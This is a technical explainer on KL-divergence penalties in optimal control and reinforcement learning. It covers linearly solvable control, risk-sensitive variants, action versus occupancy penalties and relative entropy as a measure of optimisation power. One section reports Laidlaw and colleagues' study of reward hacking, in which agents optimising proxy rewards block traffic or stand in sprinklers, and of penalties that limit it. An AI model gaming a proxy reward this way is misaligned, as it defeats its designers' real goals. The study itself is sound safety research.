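Because of the factor 1/σ², halving the noise quadruples the relative entropy of the same push. Suppose a boat must move half a metre in one minute with no drift, and it uses a steady push. If σ is 1 (in metres and minutes), the relative entropy is 0.5²/2 = 0.125 nats. At σ = 0.5 it is 0.5 nats, and at σ = 0.25 it is 2 nats. The fuel needed is the same in all three cases, but with less noise the boat would be less likely to move that far without the push. Half a metre is half a standard deviation of the passive motion in the first case and two standard deviations in the last.

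The optimal controller therefore moves the boat less when the water is calmer. Suppose the boat starts one metre from a mooring with a minute left, and the final penalty is twice the squared distance from the mooring. With a penalty of 1 per nat of KL divergence, the path-integral formula gives an average final position 1/(1 + 4σ²) metres short of the mooring. That is 0.2 metres for σ = 1, 0.5 metres for σ = 0.5 and 0.8 metres for σ = 0.25, and in still water the boat would hardly move.

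An engineer who knows the price of fuel can avoid this by changing λ, the weight on each nat of KL divergence. In the formulation of Theodorou and colleagues, the effort cost is ½Ru², and λ must equal Rσ² when control and noise enter in the same way. With R = 1, halving σ from 1 to 0.5 cuts λ from 1 to 0.25. With λ set this way, the boat ends 0.2 metres short on average at every noise level.

A fixed budget of nats has no such adjustment. A steady one-minute push that uses one nat moves the boat 1.41 metres at σ = 1 and 0.35 metres at σ = 0.25. A KL budget therefore limits displacement relative to the noise, so the same number of nats allows a larger physical change in a turbulent system than in a quiet one.

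### Steps of finite length

The discrete and continuous problems match less closely when control acts at intervals. At σ = 0.5, continuous steering gives the boat an expected total cost of 1.35. If the pilot can set the push only once, at the start, the lowest expected total is 1.5, because the pilot can't later correct for currents. An agent that could choose the distribution of final positions would reach 1.35 in a single step. It would move the mean by half a metre and halve the variance, whereas a single fixed push can only move the mean.

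In *Kullback-Leibler control for discrete-time nonlinear systems on continuous spaces*, Ito and Kashima (2022) identify this as a general obstacle. Even in a linear system with Gaussian noise, a controller that acts at discrete times cannot change the one-step variance, so the usual solution is only an approximation. The original assumption is, in effect, that the controller knows each disturbance in advance.

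They replace the default of no control with a random control input. The agent chooses a new distribution for that input and is penalised by the relative entropy between the resulting transitions and the default ones. The optimal distribution is the default one multiplied by the desirability of the state each input leads to, and the equation for desirability stays linear. This version is exact, but it requires as many inputs as state variables and a different next state for every input. The agent also has to randomise, because a definite input would have infinite relative entropy from a default that spreads its probability over a continuous range.

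### When the noise vanishes

*Well-Posed KL-Regularized Control via Wasserstein and Kalman-Wasserstein KL Divergences* (Stein, Datar and Ay, 2026) examines the low-noise problem in a setting with exact solutions. The system evolves by x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + w(t), where w is Gaussian noise with covariance Σ, and the state cost is quadratic. The relative-entropy penalty is ½uᵀBᵀΣ⁻¹B u, which grows without limit as Σ shrinks to zero.

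They prove that the optimal feedback then falls to zero, provided that no component of the uncontrolled state grows by a factor of 1/√γ or more per step, where γ is the per-step discount factor on future costs. If a component does grow that fast, discounting cannot offset the growth of its square, so inaction would have an infinite cost and some control remains optimal however large the penalty is. Even then, the controller leaves components below the threshold uncorrected. The feedback also vanishes when the penalty applies to entire trajectories over a finite time, so the failure is not caused by applying the penalty at each step.

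Stein and colleagues study two replacements for relative entropy based on optimal transport, the mathematics of moving probability from one place to another as efficiently as possible. Relative entropy between two different, exactly known positions is infinite however close they are, whereas a transport measure depends on the distance between them. For Gaussians of equal covariance, the Wasserstein version is half the squared distance between the means, regardless of noise. The Kalman–Wasserstein version equals the relative entropy after adding a fixed amount of noise to both distributions. Users of Kalman filters, a standard method for estimating a system's state, already add noise in this way to fix numerical problems.

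Their formula shows the difference in a very small case. Take a single variable that stays where it is apart from control and noise, with a state cost of half its square and γ = 0.9. The optimal controller corrects the following share of any displacement at each step:

| Noise variance | Relative entropy | Wasserstein version | Kalman–Wasserstein version, added variance 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 59% | 99% |
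| 1 | 59% | 59% | 71% |
| 0.01 | 5.6% | 59% | 59% |
| 0.0001 | 0.09% | 59% | 59% |

Stein and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated mass on a line. With little noise, the relative-entropy controller let the mass swing widely and came close to instability, while the replacements damped the motion. They also used linear approximations to design controllers for balancing a pole on a cart, then ran them on the full nonlinear system. The relative-entropy controller again produced large oscillations. Both are standard test problems with known dynamics, and Stein and colleagues leave reinforcement learning to future work.

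If the noise is equally strong in every direction, the Wasserstein penalty is the relative entropy multiplied by the noise variance, which is equivalent to the falling weight per nat described above. If the noise is unequal, relative entropy suppresses control in directions with little noise, whereas the Wasserstein penalty weights all directions equally.

Unlike relative entropies, the replacements' penalties for single steps do not in general add up to the penalty for the whole trajectory. The replacements also do not measure how improbable the controlled behaviour would have been under the default. This does not matter for steering a cart, because the controller should keep steering when noise is low. But if the aim is to limit an agent's departure from its default, the large penalty that relative entropy gives at low noise is arguably correct, because in a nearly deterministic system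 almost any deliberate push produces something that would not have happened by chance.

### Averse to risk or drawn to it

Noise also makes costs vary from one attempt to the next. The agents so far minimise the average and are indifferent to this variation. Dvijotham and Todorov (2012), in *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control*, add an attitude to risk while keeping the equation linear. Their agent minimises

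(1/α) log E[ exp(α × total cost) ]

where E is the expected value. For small α this is roughly the mean cost plus α/2 times its variance. A positive α therefore makes the agent risk-averse, and a negative α makes it risk-seeking.

To preserve linearity, they also replace relative entropy with a Rényi divergence, a family of measures indexed by α:

D_α = log( Σ p(x'|x)^α u(x'|x)^(1−α) ) / ( α(α − 1) )

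As α approaches zero, this becomes KL(u||p) and the objective becomes the ordinary average. For any α other than 1, the function z(x) = exp(−(1 − α)v(x)) satisfies

z(x) = exp( −(1 − α) q(x) ) G[z](x)

and the optimal transition probabilities are still proportional to p(x'|x) exp(−v(x')). The risk attitude affects them only through v. In the two-state chain, α = 0.5 raises the chance of moving from A to B from 0.82 to 0.84, and from B to the goal from 0.96 to 0.98, since firmer control makes a long delay less likely. At α = −0.5 the chances are 0.80 and 0.94.

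The same equation can also describe a game between the controller and a second player. For positive α, the second player is an adversary who sees the controller's chosen probabilities and changes them to raise the cost, with a penalty of 1/α per nat of change. A larger α lowers this penalty, so the controller prepares for worse luck. At α = 1 the optimal value equals the expected state cost of leaving the passive dynamics alone, and above 1 the adversary has the advantage. For negative α, the second player helps the controller.

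Dvijotham and Todorov tested three values of α on a point mass moving over two hills, with a state cost that fell with height. One hill was slightly taller but steep, so a small disturbance could send the mass down its side. The other was broader. The controller kept the mass mostly on the tall hill with α = −0.1 and mostly on the broad hill with α = 0.1. Under the risk-neutral controller, the mass spent almost equal time on each.

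Changing α in a discrete problem alters both the attitude to risk and the control cost. In continuous motion, it changes only the attitude to risk. The control cost stays quadratic because every Rényi divergence in this family equals the relative entropy for Gaussians of equal covariance.

When α is between 0 and 1, the generalised divergence can stay finite even if the agent gives some probability to a state that the default rules out. The optimal agent still never goes there, because each of its transition probabilities is a multiple of the default one.

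### Problems with a fixed list of actions

Many decisions are choices from a short list, such as the ten repair levels for the wearing machine. Todorov converts such a problem into a linearly solvable one by looking for passive dynamics and state costs that reproduce the original prices. If action a leads to next states with probabilities p̃(x'|x,a) and costs ℓ̃(x,a), the new problem must satisfy

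q(x) + KL( p̃(·|x,a) || p(·|x) ) = ℓ̃(x,a)

for every action. The unknowns are q(x) and the default probabilities p(x'|x).

The equations look nonlinear, but Todorov solves them with linear algebra. Write c(x') = q(x) − log p(x'|x). Each action then gives one linear equation:

Σ p̃(x'|x,a) c(x') = ℓ̃(x,a) − Σ p̃(x'|x,a) log p̃(x'|x,a)

Everything on the right-hand side is known. Because the default probabilities must sum to one, c determines both q(x) = −log Σ exp(−c(x')) and p(x'|x), which is exp(−c(x')) divided by the same sum. If there are more actions than possible next states, an exact conversion may not exist. If there are fewer, several may exist, and Todorov suggests choosing among them to improve the approximation.

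The fitted default need not correspond to doing nothing. When relative entropy is measured from the machine's unrepaired wear, repair costs only about 0.51 per nat. One exact solution sets the cost at 1 per nat. Away from the ends of the scale, its default has the machine improve with probability 0.245 instead of 0.1, and it lowers the state cost by 0.069 to compensate. All ten repair levels then have their original costs. This default is chosen to reproduce those costs, and relative entropy from it no longer measures how far the owner has departed from leaving the machine alone.

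After solving the linear problem, Todorov replaces each optimal distribution with the listed action whose transition probabilities are closest. On the machine, he compared the approximate cost-to-go with the exact one at all 5,000 combinations of state and time. The approximation accounted for 99.3 percent of the variation in the exact values (R² = 0.993). The resulting repair policy cost 0.9 percent more than the optimal policy, while choosing repairs at random cost 64 percent more. Comparing the policies' costs is more informative than the R², because closely matched values can still lead to poor choices where two actions are nearly tied.

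Todorov had no theoretical error bounds for the method when he published it, and relied on its accuracy in practice. An exact conversion keeps every original action at its original cost and adds many new ones, so the converted problem can never have a higher optimal cost than the original. This does not limit how far below the true cost the approximation may fall, or how much the final replacement by listed actions may lose.

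## Charging for transitions, actions or visited states

Todorov's conversion of the repair problem penalises departures from the default distribution over next states. The machine's owner can choose any distribution the default allows, including ones that no repair level produces. Reinforcement learning usually penalises the difference between the agent's distribution over actions and that of a reference policy. A third version compares how often the agent and the reference policy visit each state over time. All three are called KL penalties, but they can have very different values for the same behaviour.

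### Three formulas

Write π(a|x) for the probability that the agent takes action a in state x, π₀(a|x) for the same probability under the reference policy, and p(x'|x,a) for the probability that action a leads to x'. Each policy produces a distribution over next states:

u(x'|x) = Σ π(a|x) p(x'|x,a)

p(x'|x) = Σ π₀(a|x) p(x'|x,a)

Both sums run over the actions. Todorov's cost for one step is the relative entropy between the two results:

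KL(u||p) = Σ u(x'|x) log( u(x'|x) / p(x'|x) )

The action version leaves out the environment's response:

KL(π||π₀) = Σ π(a|x) log( π(a|x) / π₀(a|x) )

The third version uses the occupancy measure μ(x,a), the distribution of states and actions that a policy visits. With a discount factor γ below 1, it is

μ(x,a) = (1 − γ) Σ γ^t × (probability of being in x and taking a at step t)

One can sample from it by running the policy, ending the run with probability 1 − γ after each step, and noting the last state and action. At γ = 0.99, such a run lasts 100 steps on average. If μ₀ is the occupancy measure of the reference policy, the cost is

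KL(μ||μ₀) = Σ μ(x,a) log( μ(x,a) / μ₀(x,a) )

This is a single number for the whole policy, whereas the other two formulas give a cost for each step.

The next-state and action costs are equal when, from each state, every action leads deterministically to a different next state. Then u(x'|x) equals π(a|x) for the one action a that leads to x', the same holds for the default, and the two sums have the same terms. Walking on a graph is an example, since choosing an action means choosing a neighbour.

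If two buttons do the same thing and the reference policy presses each half the time, always pressing the left one has an action divergence of 0.693 nats and a next-state divergence of zero. The two divergences also differ when actions have random effects. Suppose the left button leads to a good state with probability 0.6 and the right button with probability 0.4. Always pressing left still has an action divergence of 0.693 nats, but it raises the chance of the good state only from 0.5 to 0.6, which is a next-state divergence of 0.020 nats. An agent that chose transitions directly could make the good state certain with a divergence of 0.693 nats, but an agent that can only press the buttons cannot raise its probability above 0.6.

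### Treating luck as control

A lottery pays 10 with probability 0.01 and nothing otherwise, so its expected value is 0.1. Consider an agent that is free to choose transitions at a price of λ = 1. With rewards in place of costs, Todorov's soft minimum becomes a soft maximum, and the agent values the lottery at

λ log Σ p(x') exp( reward(x')/λ ) = ln( 0.01 e^10 + 0.99 ) = 5.4

It values a sure payment of 1 at exactly 1, so it prefers the lottery.

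The figure of 5.4 assumes that the agent can rig the draw. Exponential tilting raises the chance of winning from 1 percent to 99.6 percent, which gives an expected prize of 9.96 and a control cost of 4.56. The figure is correct if the agent can influence the draw at one unit per nat. An agent that values the draw at 5.4 without having that influence gives up a sure 1 for an average of 0.1, and it would still give up the sure 1 if the chance of winning were one in 12,000.

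The mistake grows as λ, the weight on the KL penalty, gets smaller. At λ = 10 the agent values the lottery at 0.17 and rightly takes the sure payment, but at λ = 0.1 it values the lottery at 9.5.

The formula also gives little weight to unlikely losses, even large ones. A bet that pays 2 with probability 0.99 and otherwise loses 1,000 has an expected value of −8.02. At λ = 1 the agent values it at 1.99, because ruling out the loss has a control cost of only −ln 0.99, or about 0.01.

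The formula works for continuous motion, such as steering a boat, because the pilot can respond to each disturbance as it comes, but it doesn't suit a lottery, where the player can do nothing between buying the ticket and the draw.

### Holding the dynamics fixed

The mistake arises easily when one treats control as a problem of inference. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, attaches to each step a yes-or-no variable that is "yes" with probability exp(reward), after subtracting a constant if necessary to keep rewards below zero. He then asks which actions are probable given that every answer is yes. If R(x,a) is the reward and V(x') the value of the next state, the value of taking action a in state x is

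Q(x,a) = R(x,a) + log Σ p(x'|x,a) exp( V(x') )

When the action's effect is deterministic, the logarithm cancels the exponential, leaving the ordinary Bellman equation. When the effect is random, the second term is the lottery formula. Levine describes the resulting values as optimistic and warns that they lead to risk-seeking behaviour. Conditioning on success makes lucky outcomes more probable, as well as good actions. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) also stresses that this framework infers the agent's future observations along with its actions.

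Levine's remedy is to allow only those distributions over histories in which the environment keeps its true probabilities p(x'|x,a). The agent can then change its policy and nothing else. The transition probabilities cancel from the relative entropy, and the objective becomes expected reward minus action divergence. With a reference policy and a price λ, the equations are

Q(x,a) = R(x,a) + Σ p(x'|x,a) V(x')

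V(x) = λ log Σ π₀(a|x) exp( Q(x,a)/λ )

Future value is now an ordinary average over next states, and the soft maximum applies only to the agent's choice of action. The best policy is π₀(a|x) exp(Q(x,a)/λ), rescaled to sum to one. Levine uses a uniform reference policy, so the action divergence is a constant minus the entropy of the agent's choices, which is why this approach is called maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. In statistical terms, the agent looks for the closest approximation to the posterior that it can produce through its actions alone.

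Suppose the reference policy decides between the lottery and the sure payment by tossing a fair coin, and λ = 1. With the optimistic values of 5.4 for the lottery and 1 for the payment, the agent chooses the lottery 98.8 percent of the time. With the dynamics fixed, the lottery's value is only 0.1, and the agent chooses it 29 percent of the time. It still sometimes chooses the lottery because moving further from the coin toss would add more to the KL penalty than to the expected value.

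This correction makes the problem nonlinear. The average over next states is now inside the exponential, so the desirability exp(V) is no longer a weighted sum of later desirabilities. In *Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control*, Bhole, Mahmoudi Filabadi and colleagues (2025) combine the two versions by penalising changes to the policy and changes to the dynamics with separate weights. As the weight on changing the dynamics goes to infinity, the dynamics become fixed. When the two weights are equal, the linear equation and the path-integral formula return, and solutions to solved problems can again be combined. Bhole and colleagues argue that these properties depend on the weights being equal. The linear method therefore solves a risk-seeking problem whenever the agent cannot influence the random outcomes of its actions.

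Their framework also allows a negative weight on the KL cost of changing the dynamics, which makes the imagined changes work against the agent. With a weight of −1, the lottery is worth 0.01, and the bet with the rare loss of 1,000 is worth −995.

### From actions to trajectories

With the dynamics fixed, action divergence limits how far the agent can change what happens. Suppose the agent and the reference policy start in the same state and act in the same environment. The transition probabilities then cancel from the ratio of a history's probabilities under the two policies, leaving only action probabilities, and the chain rule gives

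KL(histories) = expected value, under π, of Σ KL( π(·|xt) || π₀(·|xt) )

The divergence between complete histories is therefore exactly the total action divergence.

Now discard the actions and keep only the states. The data-processing inequality implies that discarding information can never increase relative entropy. To prove it here, factor the probability of each history into the probability of its states and the probability of its actions given those states. The logarithm of the ratio splits into two terms, and so does its average:

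KL(histories) = KL(state trajectories) + expected KL(actions given states)

The last term is itself a relative entropy and cannot be negative, so

KL(state trajectories) ≤ total action divergence

The same bound holds for anything calculated from a history, including whether a particular accident occurred. By the chain rule, the divergence between state trajectories is the sum of the next-state divergences, so Todorov's total cost never exceeds the total action cost of the same policy. In the example of the two unreliable buttons, Todorov's cost is 0.020 nats and the action cost is 0.693 nats.

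A similar argument covers occupancy. Consider runs that end with probability 1 − γ after each step. Both policies have the same chance of ending, so that factor cancels too. The run reaches step t with probability γ^t, and the last state and action are part of its history. Therefore

KL(μ||μ₀) ≤ expected value, under π, of Σ γ^t KL( π(·|xt) || π₀(·|xt) )

### Small changes in action, large changes in outcome

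Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, find that penalising action divergence is often a poor safeguard in practice, although these bounds seem to make it safe. They study agents that optimise a proxy reward, a measured objective that stands in for what the designers want. Each proxy correlates with the true reward as long as the agent behaves like the reference policy. They define reward hacking as optimising the proxy and earning less true reward than the reference policy does.

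Four of their five environments are simulated control tasks:

- **Traffic.** Computer-driven cars share a highway and its on-ramp with human drivers. The designers want short journeys, but the proxy is average speed. An agent that optimises the proxy stops a car on the ramp, so the highway flows freely while the cars behind it wait indefinitely.
- **Pandemic.** The agent sets the level of lockdown in a model of COVID-19, and the proxy omits some of the political cost.
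- **Glucose.** The agent gives insulin to simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. The true reward measures health risk, and the proxy gives priority to the price of insulin.
- **Tomatoes.** A robot waters plants on a small grid. The proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear to be watered.

The reference policies in the first three tasks imitate, respectively, a standard model of human driving, a mixture of real and hand-written lockdown strategies, and a conventional insulin controller. On the grid, the reference is a policy trained on the true reward, with a 10 percent chance of a random action at each step.

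The glucose task shows how an action penalty can fail. If a policy gives slightly less insulin than the reference at each step, its actions stay close to the reference's, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared penalties on actions with penalties on occupancy, and relative entropy with the chi-squared divergence:

χ²(μ||μ₀) = Σ μ(x,a)² / μ₀(x,a) − 1

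Relative entropy averages the logarithm of μ/μ₀, whereas chi-squared averages μ/μ₀ − 1. If the agent visits a state 100 times as often as the reference policy does, that state counts as 4.6 in the first average and 99 in the second.

Occupancy measures are too large to calculate directly in most problems, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained a second neural network to distinguish the agent's states and actions from those of the reference policy. This network's output estimates log(μ/μ₀). They used the estimate to compute a penalty, which they subtracted from the reward. Training broke down with numerical errors unless they capped the penalty, but making the cap ten times larger or smaller changed little.

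They trained every version with five random seeds at each of several values of λ. The table gives the median true reward at the best λ. Higher is better, and "occupancy" refers to states and actions together.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy without penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
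| Action KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Action chi-squared | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| Occupancy KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 |
| Occupancy chi-squared | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| Trained on true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

The difference between action and occupancy penalties is clearest in the glucose task. Laidlaw and colleagues tried 21 settings of the action penalties, and none beat the reference policy. The chi-squared occupancy penalty closed 86 percent of the gap between the reference policy and an agent trained on the true reward. But in the traffic task, the action penalties did nearly as well as the occupancy penalties.

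The case for chi-squared over relative entropy is weaker. The best result in the pandemic task, −10.24, came from relative entropy applied to visited states without actions, and it closed only about a fifth of the gap. In traffic, the states-only chi-squared penalty reached −2.18, worse than either action penalty. For the tomato task, the full results include an occupancy KL setting with a reward of 7.32, which is better than the one in the summary table but still well below 9.17. Laidlaw and colleagues also chose the best λ using the true reward, which a designer who needs a proxy usually cannot do.

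The fifth environment is the fine-tuning of a small language model. Action and occupancy divergence coincide here, so only the choice between KL divergence and chi-squared matters. A larger reward model supplied the "true" reward. The original model scored 16.37, the KL penalty raised this to 16.81, and the chi-squared penalty raised it to 16.94. Another language model compared the fine-tuned models' answers with the original's. One of the five KL runs won only 12 percent of these comparisons, while all five chi-squared runs won between 52 and 54 percent.

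### A guarantee for the true reward

Laidlaw and colleagues derive the chi-squared penalty from a bound. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the reference policy, and measure the gain in each reward in standard deviations under that policy. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × ( proxy gain − √( (1 − r²) χ²(μ||μ₀) ) )

This follows from writing the standardised proxy as r times the standardised true reward plus a remainder. Under the reference policy, the remainder has mean zero and variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a change of policy can raise the remainder's mean by at most √((1 − r²)χ²). Any proxy gain beyond this amount must come from the true reward. The bound applies only if the agent never does anything that has zero probability under the reference policy.

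Taking the square root of chi-squared matters for small changes in behaviour. Halving such a change roughly halves the proxy gain, but reduces both relative entropy and chi-squared to about a quarter. Under a penalty proportional to either divergence, the optimiser therefore still gains from some small change, even if that change is harmful. The square root of chi-squared shrinks in proportion to the change, so a large enough multiple of it can outweigh the proxy gain at every scale.

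A positive right-hand side guarantees an improvement, but calculating it requires an estimate of r, the correlation with a reward that the designers have not managed to specify. The right-hand side may also never become positive. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a problem in which some policy improves both rewards but the bound doesn't guarantee any improvement.

### Per-step and total divergence

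Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that penalising action divergence cannot give a comparable guarantee. Their counterexample has a state C with true reward 1 and proxy reward −1, and a state D with the two rewards reversed. Two other states, where the rewards agree, keep the overall correlation positive. The reference policy moves from C to D with probability 1 − γ at each step and can never return. A second policy makes the move with twice that probability. For r = 0.5, the second policy compares with the reference as follows, with occupancy measured over states:

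| γ | Average action divergence per step | Total action divergence | Occupancy divergence | Loss of true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.0038 | 0.038 | 0.013 | 0.080 |
| 0.99 | 0.00033 | 0.033 | 0.014 | 0.083 |
| 0.999 | 0.000032 | 0.032 | 0.014 | 0.083 |

The proxy reward rises by as much as the true reward falls. As the horizon lengthens, the loss stays almost the same while the average divergence per step shrinks towards zero. In the proof, the penalty on average divergence is fixed first, and γ is then set close enough to 1 to make that penalty negligible.

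This is consistent with the data-processing bound, which applies to the total divergence. The total is the average divided by 1 − γ, and in every row it exceeds the occupancy divergence. A penalty on average divergence would need a coefficient above 21 at γ = 0.9, 254 at γ = 0.99 and about 2,600 at γ = 0.999 to make the second policy unattractive. A coefficient of 2.6 on total divergence is enough in all three cases, although a smaller change in the same direction would still be worthwhile.

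The distinction between average and total cannot by itself explain the experiments. In the four control tasks γ was always 0.99, so replacing the average with the total would only have multiplied λ by 100, and Laidlaw and colleagues had already tried a wide range of values. A likelier explanation is that the bound holds in only one direction. A small total action divergence keeps the visited states close to the default, but a large one need not change them much. If the default presses two identical buttons equally often, always pressing the same one adds up to 69 nats over 100 steps without affecting the visited states. An action penalty large enough to prevent the slow drift in glucose may therefore also prevent changes that would help the patient.

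Occupancy KL equals total action divergence when the horizon is a single step, because the policy doesn't influence the starting state. Laidlaw and colleagues show that the two are also equal when effects are certain and only one sequence of actions leads to each state. This holds when a language model adds words to a text, since the text so far records every earlier choice. It also holds when replies from a user or a tool are random, provided the state is the complete transcript, because the transition probabilities cancel. If the state describes the outside world instead, several histories can lead to the same state, and occupancy KL can be smaller than total action divergence.

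Because occupancy averages over time, it gives little weight to brief events. Suppose the agent raises the probability of an event from 1 percent to certainty, and the event lasts only for the first step and has no later effects. The divergence between histories is then at least 4.6 nats. At γ = 0.99, the first step makes up 1 percent of the occupancy measure, so the divergence between visited states can be as low as 0.036 nats. An occupancy penalty therefore works better against harm that builds up over many steps, as in the glucose task, than against harm done in a single step.

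## Relative entropy as a measure of optimisation power

All the penalties so far compare an agent's behaviour with a default, without reference to its preferences. An agent that moves events far from their default course may be serving its goals well, badly or not at all, or may have no goals. A bound on relative entropy therefore bounds optimisation only if distance from the default has some link with how well the agent achieves its goals.

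### The share of outcomes at least as good

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a way to measure such success. Rank all possible outcomes by preference, and find the probability that the default would have produced one at least as good as the outcome achieved. Optimisation power is minus the base-2 logarithm of that probability:

optimisation power of x = −log₂ P( an outcome at least as good as x, under the default )

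An outcome in the best quarter scores 2 bits, a one-in-a-million outcome about 20 bits and a one-in-a-trillion outcome about 40. The logarithm keeps the numbers manageable, because real optimisers often hit targets far smaller than one in a trillion. Yudkowsky's example is a play as good as Shakespeare's, which would almost never result from reordering the letters of a book at random.

The measure does not depend on how the agent found the outcome. A reader of Yudkowsky's post compared an agent that climbs the only hill in a landscape with one that finds the highest of many peaks. If the two summits are equally rare, the agents score the same, though the second search seems harder. Yudkowsky replied that he was measuring the size of the target, and that difficulty depends on who is searching. Another reader pointed out that wealth and power also let people reach outcomes that were improbable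 beforehand.

### Sampling from the best fraction

Consider an agent that draws from the default distribution p but only ever accepts the best fraction f of outcomes. Such an agent is a quantilizer, whose safety guarantees are a separate matter. It gives each accepted outcome probability u(x) = p(x)/f and every other outcome probability zero. The ratio u/p is 1/f wherever the agent goes, so its average logarithm is

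KL(u||p) = log(1/f)

For the best sixteenth of outcomes, the relative entropy is 2.77 nats, or 4 bits. If the goal is only to land in that sixteenth, all outcomes in it rank equally, and Yudkowsky's measure also gives each of them 4 bits.

If an agent is certain to reach a set of outcomes that has probability f under default behaviour, its relative entropy from the default is at least log(1/f). The agent must raise the probability of that set from f to 1, and by the data-processing inequality the whole distribution must diverge by at least as much as the probability of that one event does. When the set contains every outcome at least as good as the worst one the agent might produce, log(1/f) is the optimisation power of that worst outcome, so relative entropy is never smaller than this optimisation power.

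For other agents the two measures differ, because relative entropy describes a policy while optimisation power describes an outcome. An agent that follows the default has a relative entropy of zero, but one time in a thousand its outcome is among the best thousandth, which counts as about 10 bits of optimisation power. The measures still differ when optimisation power is averaged over outcomes. In Todorov's coin example, where tails is preferred and the best choice lands tails 73 percent of the time, the average optimisation power is 0.73 bits. The default, a fair coin, averages 0.5 bits, and the relative entropy between the two coins is 0.16 bits.

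### The best of n draws

Best-of-n sampling is another simple way to optimise. Draw n outcomes from the default and keep the one with the highest score. To find its relative entropy, give every outcome a rank t between 0 and 1, equal to the share of default outcomes that score lower. If outcomes never tie, t is uniform under the default. The best of n draws ranks below t only if all n of them do, which has probability t^n, so its density is n t^(n−1). Hence

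KL = ∫ n t^(n−1) log( n t^(n−1) ) dt = log n + (n − 1) × (average of log t) = log n − (n − 1)/n

since log t averages −1/n for the best draw. With n = 16 the result is 1.84 nats, and with n = 1,000 it is 5.91. Sampling from the best sixteenth has a higher relative entropy than taking the best of 16 draws, because the best of 16 misses the top sixteenth 36 percent of the time.

The next table compares four agents on a scale without ties, with both measures in nats.

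| Agent | Relative entropy | Average optimisation power |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the default | 0 | 1.00 |
| Takes the best of 16 draws | 1.84 | 3.38 |
| Samples from the best sixteenth | 2.77 | 3.77 |
| Samples from the worst sixteenth | 2.77 | 0.03 |

The default averages 1 nat of optimisation power through luck alone. Subtracting this nat makes the optimisation power of sampling from the best sixteenth of outcomes equal to its relative entropy from the default. Taking the best of 16 draws has more optimisation power than relative entropy, 2.38 nats against 1.84, after the same subtraction. An agent that samples from the worst sixteenth has the same relative entropy as one that samples from the best sixteenth, but achieves almost nothing that it wants.

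Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that the best-of-n formula is only an upper bound on the divergence when the same outcome can turn up more than once. Work on language models often treats it as exact. Their example is a model with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. The best of n draws is the better answer with probability 1 − 2^(−n), so the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.693 nats. The formula gives 1.84 nats at n = 16 and rises without limit as n increases.

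The error is small when repeats are unlikely. Beirami and colleagues show that if no answer has a probability above δ, the formula overestimates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For n = 16 that is 480δ, so the error stays below 0.01 nats when every answer has a probability below 1 in 48,000. Long answers usually meet such a condition, but one-word answers often don't. For those cases, Beirami and colleagues propose an estimate that uses the default probability of the selected answer and never exceeds the old formula. They conjecture, but have not proved, that its average is never below the true divergence. Tens of thousands of random numerical tests are consistent with this.

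### Selection and control

In best-of-n sampling, the default is not in dispute because anyone can sample from it again. Demski (2019) argues in *Selection vs Control* that this is true of only one of two kinds of optimisation. A selection process tries options, gets feedback on each and outputs one. Natural selection and most search algorithms work this way. A control process, such as a heat-seeking missile, follows a single path, and every decision along it counts. The target the missile hits is small only relative to the paths it might have taken, which someone has to specify.

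Suppose a thermostat keeps a room within a degree of 20 °C through the winter. If the room would have been that warm one time in a thousand with the heating off, the thermostat scores about 10 bits. If the baseline is instead heating that runs constantly and gets the temperature right one time in eight, it scores 3 bits. If the baseline is another thermostat that works just as well, it scores zero. Only the baseline differs between these cases. Todorov's papers stipulate the passive dynamics, but outside a mathematical problem the choice of baseline is open to dispute. A controller's goal may also have to be guessed, because the target may not appear anywhere inside it.

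Many agents combine selection and control. A chess program selects among moves in its search and then controls a real game, in which it cannot take a move back. Demski notes that such a search can only be as good as its model. An agent that picks the best of a million plans according to its model has moved 12.8 nats from its default distribution over plans, but if the model is wrong, the plan may do no better in the world than an average one.

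The boundary between selection and control is not sharp. Demski considers defining selection as optimisation where only the final output matters, but rejects this definition because natural selection has consequences throughout the process. Demski also allows that selection and control may be two ways of analysing the same system. If so, both analyses use the same relative-entropy formula, but they differ in whether p is an observed distribution or an assumption about what would have happened.

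### Attempts to repair the measure

Yudkowsky's measure depends only on the order of outcomes, so it can give the worse of two policies a higher score. Take three outcomes that are equally likely under the default, with utilities 0, 9 and 10. An agent that always gets the middle one has a utility of 9 and scores log₂(3/2) = 0.58 bits. An agent that gets the best half the time and the worst half the time has an expected utility of 5, which is below the default's 6.33, yet it averages 0.79 bits.

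One repair weights each outcome by how far its utility exceeds that of the worst possible outcome. The score then depends on what share of the default's expected utility, measured from that worst outcome, comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. In the example, the best outcome contributes 10/19 of the total and scores 0.93 bits. But adding an imaginary catastrophe with utility −1,000 and no chance of happening raises the score to 1.58 bits. As the catastrophe gets worse, the weights even out and the measure approaches Yudkowsky's original.

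This problem affects any measure that averages a score over outcomes, ranks policies in the same order as expected utility, and is zero when expected utility hasn't changed. The score of each outcome must be its utility, shifted and rescaled, because two functions whose averages always rank policies identically can differ only in that way. The measure is therefore a constant times the gain in expected utility.

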